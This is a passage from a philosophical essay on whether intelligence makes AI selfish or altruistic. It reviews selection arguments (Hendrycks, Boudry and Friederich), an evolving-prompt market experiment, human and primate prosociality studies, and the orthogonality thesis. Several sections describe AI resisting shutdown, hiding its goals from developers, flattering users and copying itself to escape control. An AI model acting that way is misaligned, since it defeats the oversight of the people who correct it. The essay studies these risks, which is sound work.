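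Another example is an AI that controls a city's traffic. A man who hates the machine removes some of its memory, and it notices that it can no longer model the traffic properly. It might not see this as an attack on *itself*, because it may have no more reason to treat its memory, programs and goals as one precious object than to treat any other useful equipment that way. Humans group things this way from the start. Yudkowsky's explanation is that natural selection acted mainly on individuals, so human drives and emotions evolved around the person who has them. He describes an observer-centred goal system as "something that's added, not something that's taken away."

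He supports this by looking at what humans value. If having goals automatically made a mind value itself, he argues, people would value the part of their brain that holds their goals. Instead, they value the whole person, which is the unit that survived and reproduced. This is good evidence that human self-concern evolved. Self-concern could also arise in other ways, since programmers could give a machine the final goal of looking after itself, deliberately or by accident.

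Yudkowsky's conclusion that an AI "isn't selfish or altruistic" is too broad. The AI he hoped to build would want the people around it to do well for their own sake, which makes it altruistic even if it has never had to overcome selfishness. The conclusion is more accurate as a claim about the default, since an AI has no concern for itself or for others unless something puts it there.

His argument is also strongest for a machine whose goals come only from its programmers. He expected an AI to have read widely on the internet, including thousands of descriptions of people hitting back, and assumed it would learn about retaliation without coming to desire it. Experiments with language models can test whether training on human writing also passes on human desires, but nobody could have run them in 2001.

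### Four hard cases

A mind's final goals determine whether it is an egoist or an altruist, and its behaviour can be a poor guide to them.

The machine that only computes digits of pi is neither an egoist nor an altruist. This would be true even if it resisted anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't compute digits while it is off. It would look selfish, but it would be protecting itself only as a means of computing digits. If someone offered to replace it with a faster machine and it trusted the offer, it would accept, while an egoist would refuse. A nursing robot might also protect itself only so that it can go on caring for its patients. If it wants them to recover for their own sake, it is an altruist.

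A machine that regards its copies as itself is harder to classify as an altruist or an egoist. Suppose an AI runs on a hundred computers, and each copy wants all hundred to fare well. If one copy can do badly while another does well, then each cares about the welfare of others and is an altruist, even if it calls this concern self-interest. If the computers instead run a single mind with a single welfare, and that mind wants only its own welfare, it is an egoist. In both cases, the concern doesn't extend to humans.

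Selection could make such copies very loyal to one another. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so Hamilton's rule favours any sacrifice from which the others gain more than the helper loses. But an AI that wanted only to have as many copies as possible would be neither an egoist nor an altruist, because its final goal, like the pi machine's, would be a number rather than anyone's welfare.

A machine that serves a single person could be an altruist, an egoist or neither. It is an altruist if it wants her to flourish for her own sake, even if it would ruin everyone else to help her. It is an egoist if it serves her only because she keeps it in comfortable conditions. It is neither if it wants only to carry out her orders and would just as readily carry out one that harmed her. Machines of all three kinds might behave the same way for years.

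### The case that selection will make AI systems selfish

If selfishness comes from natural selection, it could also arise in machines that undergo natural selection. Hendrycks argues that machines will undergo it. Selection can happen without DNA because it needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals must vary, new individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

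Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies will adapt them to different tasks, which creates variation. Developers build new systems by copying and modifying old ones, and customers adopt some systems more than others. AI generations can also be short, so millions of them could pass within a human lifetime.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems with fewer scruples. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while another is so involved in a firm's daily work that switching it off would be a disaster. The second is more likely to survive and spread. No system has to want to survive for this to happen, and Hendrycks says he uses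 "selfish" to describe behaviour, whatever the intent.

He also doubts that the causes of altruism in nature will protect humans. Hamilton's rule and the repeated prisoner's dilemma make this plausible. Humans and AI systems share no ancestors, so helping a human does nothing to spread an AI's design through kinship. And if AI systems become so capable that they lose little when humans refuse to cooperate, reciprocity won't protect humans either.

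Reciprocity might still work through human support for AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems whose help to humans reduces their own immediate reproduction but strengthens the humans who maintain them. In the model, selection can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. This can happen even though the AI systems don't think about human welfare. But if their help is too poorly targeted, selection doesn't favour helping.

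### Wolves, dogs and chatbots

Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's three conditions may hold for AI, but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions also hold for dogs, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet humans have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, and have often killed the aggressive ones. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but reaches his conclusion by thinking of *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

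Biologists usually call a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction. *The selfish machine* argues that AI is thoroughly domesticated by this standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Developers decide which systems to build, copy and abandon, and they try to remove signs of deceit or a desire for power. But domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

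Commercial competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders shaped crops and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA, though they admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when some varieties of potato turned poisonous.

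*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with them and identifies a different danger. Because people keep the AI systems they find useful, selection favours systems that please their users, including users with false or unhealthy beliefs. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour flattery, since a system that only appears useful can spread as well as a useful one. Flattery isn't altruism, because someone who wants another person's approval may have no interest in her welfare. It doesn't have to be egoism either, since a system could have pleasing users as its final goal and no concern for its own welfare.

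### An experiment with bankrupt prompts

This dispute had mostly been about hypothetical cases until Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) applied selection to real AI agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They put 20 agents in a market and gave them 25 rounds of difficult arithmetic. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a randomly reworded version of a successful agent's.

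Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers had no penalty, but each *token* of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. At the start, agents in this market used an average of 309 tokens per answer, so a typical agent lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round.

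| Condition (10 runs each) | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement, no market | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Charging for tokens caused accuracy to collapse, although the market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. The model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so selection for short answers also made wrong answers more common. Some surviving prompts described the agent as "a silent calculator" or included the words "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. The rewording process probably did not cause the collapse, because accuracy tended to rise in the random condition.

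The agents that survived took payment for useless answers, which Pilgrim and colleagues compare to the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes. But no agent was pursuing its own interests, since none knew the market's rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. The experiment shows that selection can produce selfish-looking behaviour in AI systems within 25 rounds, but gives no evidence that it produces egoists.

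It also weakens the reassurance offered by the comparison with dogs. The agents were not reproducing freely, because humans wrote the market's rules, but the population still developed a trait that was not in those rules. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for something similar, in which people change a breed without intending to. Real customers would probably notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, but they are less likely to notice errors in a legal summary or a medical explanation that they can't check.

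### When AI systems escape the breeder

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computers and money over many generations, selection could well make them selfish and hungry for power. They compare this to domestic animals "going feral". They disagree with Hendrycks mainly about how close AI is to this point.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without this control. They think the distinction is less firm than Boudry and Friederich suppose. Anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer has published it, so many people with different aims now do the selecting. Some want a system that keeps users hooked, and others want one that evades filters.

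Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that thousands of people with different aims also bred dogs and medieval crops, and that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Criminals who breed AI for fraud will get fraudulent AI, but its harmful purpose comes from them. He adds that many breeders with different aims are less likely to produce one selfish type than a single ruthless contest would be. This seems right about egoism, though AI bred for fraud would still harm people.

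A further objection is that AI developers select systems for intelligence, which might make them harder to control, whereas farmers select cows for milk, which has no effect on control. Boudry replies that chess programs have long surpassed every human player without becoming any harder to control. The example is good evidence that skill doesn't bring self-concern with it, but weaker evidence about control, because a chess program acts only on the board, while many newer systems can use computers and spend money.

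In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that developers, who act as AI's breeders, judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour in tests, which can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which systems exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution didn't produce these abilities. But Boudry and Friederich use control of reproduction as their standard for calling AI domesticated, so an AI that can copy itself onto other people's computers has one of the main abilities it would need to go feral.

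Boudry himself thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through someone's malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. One of his readers points out that feral dogs differ from wolves. They still wag their tails, because they descend from animals that humans bred. Feral AI systems might likewise keep much of their training at first, though attempts to delete them would favour those best at hiding.

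Hendrycks is right that selection can make AI systems behave badly without anyone intending it, and the arithmetic market is a small example. He is less convincing when he treats selfishness as the usual result, because the result depends on what makes a system spread. As Boudry and Friederich say, systems at present spread mainly by being capable, cheap and pleasing to customers. But their comparison is reassuring only about traits that developers can detect and want to remove. They also answer the worry that an AI might deceive its breeders by saying that such deceit presupposes selfishness, but a machine that wanted only digits of pi could have a reason to hide its goal from people who would change it.

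Even blind selection might not produce strict egoists. It would favour whatever made systems spread, which could be loyalty to a lineage of copies or an impersonal drive to multiply. Boudry and Friederich count an AI as selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals. This definition is broader than egoism, since such a machine might also care about others.

Both sides still trace selfishness to past selection, and neither treats valuing oneself as an end as part of intelligence. This agreement supports premise 2.

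## What smarter humans can tell us about other minds

People who expect a far more intelligent mind to be kinder than humans, or more ruthless, often reason from how intelligent people behave. Both inferences assume that intelligence produces these traits by itself, but it might do so only when combined with something else that every human has.

### Two models that agree about every human

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that human intelligence runs from 1 to 10 on some scale, and that there are two models of how much a mind cares about others:

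- Model A: concern = 0.2 × intelligence
- Model B: concern = 0.2 × intelligence × empathy machinery

"Empathy machinery" stands for the evolved structure that makes people care about those whose feelings they understand. In this illustration, its value is 1 in every human and 0 in a mind without it.

| Mind | Intelligence | Empathy machinery | Concern in model A | Concern in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
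| Average human | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Very intelligent human | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Enhanced human | 100 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Built mind without the machinery | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Both models fit all the human data, so measuring more humans can't show which is correct. A gardener who has only grown tomatoes in full sun may find that the plants she waters most grow tallest, but she can't conclude from this that a well-watered tomato would grow tall in a dark cellar.

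The same problem affects the inference that a more intelligent mind would be ruthless. Even if clever people gain power over others more often than dull people do, they may be using their intelligence to satisfy an evolved desire for status. A mind without that desire would need some other reason to seek power.

The argument's third premise is that making a human smarter leaves most of the evolved structure in place. The third row of the table covers this case, with an enhanced human who has ten times the intelligence of the smartest ordinary human but the same evolved structure. The two models still make the same prediction here, and they differ only when that structure is missing.

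Setting the machinery to 1 in everyone is a simplification, since its strength varies from person to person, and other species differ from humans much more. We can use these differences to test model B to some extent.

### Intelligence and generosity in humans

Swedish military records provide some of the best evidence that intelligence and kindness go together. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) compared the scores of 1.2 million men on a cognitive test, which they took when the army called them up at 18 or 19, with what the men did decades later. A man who scored one standard deviation higher (about 15 IQ points) was 41% more likely to give to charity, 30% more likely to vote in a European election and 14% more likely to have an eco-friendly car.

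Clever children may also have parents who teach them to give, so Elinder and Erixson compared the twins within 5,890 pairs. The figures fell to 26%, 11% and 13%, and differences in income, education and family situation explained little of the remaining link. The researchers identified twins by their parents and time of birth, which doesn't distinguish identical from fraternal twins, so genetic differences may still account for part of the link.

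These records show what people did but not why. Elinder and Erixson mention that generosity can be a way to impress others, and that giving costs intelligent people less because they can more easily earn the money back. In surveys of about 600 of the Swedes, the more intelligent described themselves as more altruistic, which suggests a difference in motives. But Elinder and Erixson also cite nine studies of laboratory games in which people share money. Four found that more intelligent people gave less, three found that they gave more, and two found no difference.

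Personality tests give mixed results too. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones (2023) combined 17 samples totaling 357,568 people and found a correlation of 0.26 between general mental ability and compassion. That is fairly strong for personality research, but it means ability accounts for only about 7% of the differences in compassion. Politeness had a slight negative correlation with ability, and agreeableness, the broader trait that includes compassion and politeness, had almost none. Stanek and Ones report in an appendix, *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, that leaving out their largest sample weakens some of their results but hardly changes most of them.

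More intelligent people are probably somewhat more generous. PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (2020) describes a survey that may help explain why. More intelligent people helped others more in daily life, and their ability to see another person's point of view and their concern for people in difficulty partly explained the link. Model B predicts this, because a perceptive woman is more likely to notice that a colleague is struggling, but she helps because she cares about him.

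### Cooperation when it pays

Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma separate skill from kindness more clearly. In this game, each player gains by cheating once, but both do better by cooperating over time. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran a series of these experiments with 792 participants, mostly students. In the main experiment, they gave people an intelligence test and invited them back two days later. They put high scorers and low scorers in separate groups without telling them why. Each person played with one partner after another, and after every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again.

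The high scorers and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, and the low scorers only about 40%. Their similar start suggests that the later gap didn't arise because intelligence had made people kinder.

Several details in the study by Proto and colleagues count against this. When asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. People with more agreeable personalities cooperated more in their very first round, while more intelligent people didn't. The gap appeared later, largely because low scorers more often cheated a partner right after both had cooperated. This gained them 2 units immediately but lost them far more in later rounds. In another game, where nobody could gain by abandoning a cooperative partner, the two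 groups cooperated equally well.

Proto and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma with only a 50% chance of another round. Cooperation was now low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers. The payments help explain the change. In each round, two cooperators received 48 units each, two cheats received 25 each, and a player who cheated a cooperator received 50 while the cooperator received 12.

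Suppose a player faces a partner who cooperates until someone cheats and then never cooperates again. With a 75% chance of another round, she can expect 48/(1 − 0.75) = 192 units if she always cooperates. If she always cheats, she can expect 50 in the first round and 75 over the later ones, or 125 in total, which is 67 less. With a 50% chance, the totals are 96 and 75, a difference of only 21. If her partner always cheats, she loses 13 units by cooperating in the first round, whichever game they are playing. Trusting a stranger was therefore a much better bet in the longer game, and the high scorers learned to do it there. Someone who cooperated purely out of kindness would have had reason to cooperate in the shorter game too.

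Intelligence seems to help people recognise when cooperation will benefit them, which is useful to both altruists and egoists. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a meta-analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemmas at American colleges, in which cooperation was 5 to 8% higher for every additional 100 points in a college's average SAT score. But *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes an experiment in which the people who consistently maximised their own earnings had higher IQs. They may have been selfish only where they expected no later consequences.

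A superintelligence would also have to deal with partners much less able than itself. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players how intelligent their partners were. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners who scored lower. In one version of a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. But when Proto and colleagues mixed high and low scorers without revealing their scores, the earnings of both groups rose and eventually converged, so the more intelligent players were apparently not exploiting the others. The players were students, and the range of ability among them is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a superintelligence, so neither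 result is much of a guide to how a superintelligence would treat people.

### Psychopaths and ethics professors

If model A were correct, people with very little concern for others would have to be very unintelligent. *Psychopathy*, a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation and impulsive behaviour, provides a test. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who developed the first formal criteria for it, thought psychopaths were usually cleverer than average, according to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*.

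Cleckley seems to have been slightly wrong. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) combined 105 correlations from 27,094 people. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.07, so intelligence accounts for about half a percent of the differences in psychopathy. The correlation between intelligence and antisocial personality disorder was somewhat stronger, at −0.13. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013) had also found almost no relation between general mental ability and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a disposition to manipulate others for gain).

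Callous people are almost as intelligent as everyone else, so something besides intelligence must explain why they care so little. A lack of empathy is the obvious candidate. *Cold hearts and dark minds* combines studies in which people with more psychopathic traits tended to be worse at understanding what others feel, with a correlation of −0.23. *Take the Money and Run* reviews research in which pairs of highly psychopathic people were more likely to end up cheating each other in the prisoner's dilemma.

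This supports model B, though not conclusively. Tests of psychopathy also measure impulsiveness, and a correlation of −0.23 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Psychopaths are also a poor guide to an artificial mind without empathy. A con man who feels nothing for his victims still wants money, excitement and admiration, desires that come from the same evolved structure as other people's, while a machine that only wanted digits of pi would have none of them.

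Professional ethicists provide a different test of whether moral understanding brings moral motivation. They spend their working lives reasoning about right and wrong, so if it does, they should behave better than their colleagues. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) collects all the measurements of ethicists' behavior that the two philosophers knew of, nearly all from their own studies. They counted missing library books, watched who left rubbish behind at conferences, checked voting records and sent professors emails that appeared to come from students.

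| Behaviour | Ethicists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Replied to a student's email | 62% | 59% |
| Paid the conference registration fee | 74% | 76% |
| Left a cup behind at a conference session | 17% | 18% |
| Ate meat from a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% |
| Reported giving at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% |

Across 17 measures, ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of cases and other philosophers in 21.1%. The difference could be due to chance, and the data rule out an advantage for ethicists of more than about 1.5 percentage points. The charity figure is an exception, but professors outside philosophy reported giving almost as often as ethicists (63%). Among library books that were off the shelf, 8.5% of ethics books were missing, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books.

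In a survey by Schwitzgebel and Rust, 60% of ethicists thought it was bad to eat meat regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But the ethicists ate meat about as often as other philosophers. In Myers and Everett's terms, they may have had more moral competence without more moral motivation.

Most of these measures concern minor duties, and Schwitzgebel and Rust accept that ethicists might be better in ways that are hard to count, such as speaking gently to their children or resisting a false ideology. Ethics may also attract people who worry about their own conduct and would have behaved worse without it. But even in humans, who have an evolved capacity for caring, a career spent thinking about morality makes no detectable difference to behavior.

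### Brain size and infant care in other primates

Comparing species tells us more than comparing humans with each other, because species differ in the structure that matters under model B. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species. An animal could, without being asked, deliver food to other members of its group but got none for itself. The human participants were three groups of kindergarten children.

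Burkart and colleagues wanted to know which features of a species predict this unprompted helping. They considered brain size, which is closely related to how well primates do on cognitive tests, and how much individuals other than the mother help care for infants. They also considered tolerance at feeding, cooperative hunting and several kinds of social bond.

Shared infant care was by far the best predictor of helping. Brain size scored 19.9 points worse without the human data and 29.3 points worse with it on AICc, a standard measure for comparing statistical models. Researchers usually regard a gap of 10 as decisive. Among the nonhuman species, those with larger brains were, if anything, slightly less helpful. Lion tamarins, small monkeys that share the care of their young, delivered food in almost every trial of their last regular session, while chimpanzees, which have far larger brains,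 rarely did. The children helped about as much as the pattern in other primates would predict for a species that shares so much infant care.

If intelligence alone produced concern for others, chimpanzees should have helped more than tamarins. Burkart and colleagues suggest that a willingness to help may instead have made complex thinking and culture possible in humans.

The evidence is thinner than the number of groups suggests. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* (2021) notes that 11 of the 15 species were represented by a single group, so one unusually generous family could have changed the result for its species. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie* notes that all the cooperative breeders in the sample besides humans belong to one family of monkeys, which may share other relevant traits. Evidence from other animals is mixed. *Sex-specific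 effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists azure-winged magpies, which breed cooperatively, among the species that have shown a tendency to help, and ravens among those that haven't. But it also lists two cooperative breeders, cotton-top tamarins and meerkats, among the species that failed to help in some experiments. The theory about infant care could therefore be wrong or incomplete. The evidence against brain size as the explanation is more secure, since chimpanzees have large brains but have not been generous in this kind of test.

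### Hall's case for virtuous machines

AI researcher J. Storrs Hall draws the opposite lesson from human history. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he observes that people lived in small, warring tribes 40,000 years ago and now live mostly at peace in societies that span continents. He claims that "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter", and expects even smarter machines to become better than humans.

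Hall supports this with the finding that criminals tend to have lower IQs. He argues that lying and stealing benefit people only in the short term, and that smarter people are more likely to realise this. An AI would have even more reason to be honest, because it could live indefinitely and would have to keep any crime hidden for all that time. It could also lack sexual jealousy, the desire for revenge and the human tendency to obey cruel orders from an authority.

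He adds that even a much more capable AI would gain from trading with people. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You spend an eight-hour day making 64 widgets, and Joe spends it making eight doohickeys. If you then give him 12 widgets for all his doohickeys, you have goods that would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone, and Joe has goods that would have taken him twelve.

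The experiments by Proto and colleagues partly support this, since their more intelligent participants learned that cheating was a bad long-term strategy. But they learned to cooperate where it benefited them, which falls short of the moral improvement Hall hopes for. In his trading example, you do better by trading with Joe than by ignoring him, but if you were strong enough to take the doohickeys, you could keep your 12 widgets too. Hall himself warns that large differences in ability among AIs could remove the pressure to return favours.

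The link between IQ and crime may also have causes that would not apply to a machine. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reply to Hall that the link may depend on how human minds work and how human societies are organised. A clever teenager, for instance, has a better chance of a well-paid job and so has more to lose by stealing a car. An AI that can't hold a job or go to prison has no such reason to obey the law.

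Another problem with Hall's historical argument is that culture explains the same facts at least as well. He says that human genes have hardly changed in 40,000 years and that people's ideas improved instead. He counts better ideas as a way of being smarter, since ethics and science both let people build on what earlier generations learned. That is a reasonable use of "smarter", but it differs from intelligence as skill at prediction and planning. Aristotle was surely more intelligent than most people alive today, yet he defended slavery and they reject it. They didn't have to work out for themselves that slavery is wrong, because they grew up among people who already thought so.

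Individual intelligence and culture overlap as explanations of moral progress, since someone had to think of the better ideas and argue for them, but they lead to different predictions. If intelligence were the main cause, the most intelligent people in a society should be as much better than their neighbours as modern people are than their warring ancestors. The Swedish men who scored higher were more generous, but not by nearly that much. If culture was the main cause, an average person raised in a decent society can be better than a genius raised in a cruel one. Culture also influenced people who could already feel sympathy and shame, so its history doesn't show how the same ideas would affect a mind that could feel neither.

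Hall concedes much of this. He writes that an AI with neither an innate moral sense nor an inherited ethic would be "a superhuman psychopath". His hope depends on people giving machines good traits that the machines would then want to keep. This is a claim about design, compatible with model B.

### From enhanced humans to built minds

The more human structure a mind keeps, the more we can learn about it from humans, and an enhanced human keeps the most. If a drug or implant made a kind woman much better at planning, she would probably still love her children and be upset by cruelty. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to aim AI at what humans would want if they knew more and thought better, depends on imagining people changed in roughly this way.

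The prediction is uncertain even for an enhanced human. In the illustration, her concern of 20 comes from extending a straight line to ten times the highest intelligence anyone has measured, and the real relationship might level off or reverse long before that. The implant might also damage the feelings it was supposed to leave alone. And she would have far more power over other people than any participant in these studies had, which could bring out motives she had no chance to act on before.

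An *emulation* is a digital copy of a particular human brain. Bostrom uses the term "predictability through inheritance" for forecasting an emulation's motives from those of the person copied. To predict the emulation of a retired nurse, someone could start by asking her friends what she was like. But Bostrom warns that copying, running or enhancing the emulation could corrupt its goals. In model B, if a copying flaw halved the empathy machinery, an emulation with an intelligence of 100 would have a concern of 10 instead of 20, and it might still seem normal in conversation. An emulation would also live very differently from the person it came from, with no body to feed and no family growing old alongside it.

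An evolved alien has no human structure, though similar pressures may have given it something comparable, such as concern for its young. If the primate results hold up, we could predict an alien's motives better from how it raised its young than from how advanced its technology was. A species in which many adults raise each infant would be more likely to help others unprompted than one in which mothers raise them alone, whichever was more intelligent. But the help might not extend beyond the group. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be sad, but not shocked, to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about creatures outside their own.

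A mind built from scratch would have the least in common with humans. Neither evidence about humans nor the mind's intelligence can show whether it cares about anyone, but some predictions can still be made by looking at the people who made it. Bostrom argues that if they know how to give a machine the goal they choose, it can be expected to pursue that goal, and to do so more skilfully the more intelligent it is. He also thinks that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build in than a set of values like a human's.

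## The orthogonality thesis and its limits

Studies of humans and other primates suggest that concern for others depends on something besides intelligence, but they can't show whether this holds for minds that nobody has built. Premise 4, that intelligence alone does not supply goals, covers those minds too. The usual defence of this wider claim is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and final goals are the other, almost every point stands for a possible agent.

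The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A goal must also guide an agent's decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), conceded that the thesis is false taken literally. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. He argued that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

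### Four claims that share a name

People who argue about orthogonality often have different claims in mind. The machine that wants only digits of pi can illustrate four of them.

| Claim | Applied to the pi machine |
|---|---|
| Possibility | A superintelligence with this final goal could exist. |
| No extra difficulty | It would be no harder to build than an equally intelligent machine with other goals, and it would think just as well. |
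| Likelihood | The superintelligences that people actually build will probably have goals about as alien as this one. |
| Stability | A machine that starts with this goal will keep it as it becomes more intelligent. |

Bostrom claims only that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He warns in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent.

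Premise 4 requires more than the possibility of superintelligences without human values. If they were possible but very rare, human values would still be a good guide to what a superintelligence would want. The premise therefore also requires that high intelligence does little by itself to make human-like values likely, though it doesn't require that alien values be nearly certain.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that successfully training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it has any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. So if agents with most possible goals would seek power, then before releasing a system, developers shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't.

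### Armstrong's three stages

Armstrong argued for possibility in three stages, starting with ideal agents and ending with superintelligences that people might build.

Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that collects as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. Someone could reward it for digits of pi or for lives saved, and the rest of the agent would work the same way. AIXI can't exist because no computer could carry out its calculations, so Armstrong imagines giving it the task of designing a machine that could exist and would pursue the same goal. If the design succeeds, a real machine with that goal is possible.

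Armstrong points out that a critic who replies that the design might fail must then believe that even an agent with unlimited intelligence would fail at the task. The critic must also believe that a highly motivated human society would fail with a million years to work on it. The society wouldn't need to care about pi, since a sufficiently powerful being could threaten to destroy the society unless it built the machine.

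The second stage concerns AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong argues that if engineers can build such a system, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had, if necessary by copying that person's brain. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. People also pursue many more things as means to an end than for their own sake. A clerk may fill in forms all day for his salary, and he might do almost anything if someone threatened him with a gun.

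Armstrong suggests building a system in which a simple program measures progress towards some goal and punishes the rest of the system whenever progress is too slow. The combined system would then work towards that goal. This is less convincing as a way to produce a final goal, because the threatened part's only goal is to avoid punishment, and it might tamper with the measurements instead. Armstrong expects that a human-like subsystem would soon adopt the goal as its own, much as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors.

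He thinks the thesis is most vulnerable at the third stage, which concerns superhuman AI. People might create a superintelligence indirectly, for instance by letting an AI improve itself, and this process might lead every such system to one of a few goals. But designers who wanted a different goal would try to prevent this. Immoral designers, for example, would do everything they could to stop their AI from becoming moral. Anyone who expects all superintelligences to converge must explain why every such attempt would fail.

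Armstrong's other argument about superhuman AI uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a less intelligent machine whose goal is to produce digits of pi. The machine asks the oracle which of its available actions would produce the most digits, then takes it. Together they form a superintelligence with the machine's goal.

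An AI with moral goals might refuse to answer, and then it wouldn't be an oracle. But every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions. To reject Armstrong's argument, a critic has to explain why nobody could ever give an agent with a different goal access to this ability.

Armstrong concludes that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of machines that people could build, but he doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for them. His argument concerns which agents can exist, so he leaves aside whether an agent's goals stay stable over time. He says the main lesson for developers is that they must work to give an AI good goals, because its intelligence won't produce them.

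### Making paperclips for pay

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, claims more than that intelligent minds with arbitrary goals are possible. It describes hypothetical aliens who offer humans a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip the humans make.

Suppose a woman accepts an offer to make paperclips. She has to estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan that produces many. She might study metallurgy, build factories and hire staff, and she would still eat. The work may be hard, but the strangeness of the goal doesn't make it intellectually harder.

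In the next step of the argument, a machine takes the woman's place. The number of paperclips a plan would produce doesn't depend on why anyone wants to know it, so a machine could do the same calculations and act on the results because it wants paperclips. It wouldn't have to overlook the pointlessness of paperclips, because the woman's plans would work just as well if she thought paperclips were pointless.

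Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the orthogonality thesis. The weak version is that, for any given goal, at least one possible agent would pursue it. The strong version is that such an agent need not be more complicated, less efficient or worse at examining itself than the goal requires. Neither version applies to impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. They also don't apply to every agent design, since some kinds of agent can care only about their own sensory signals.

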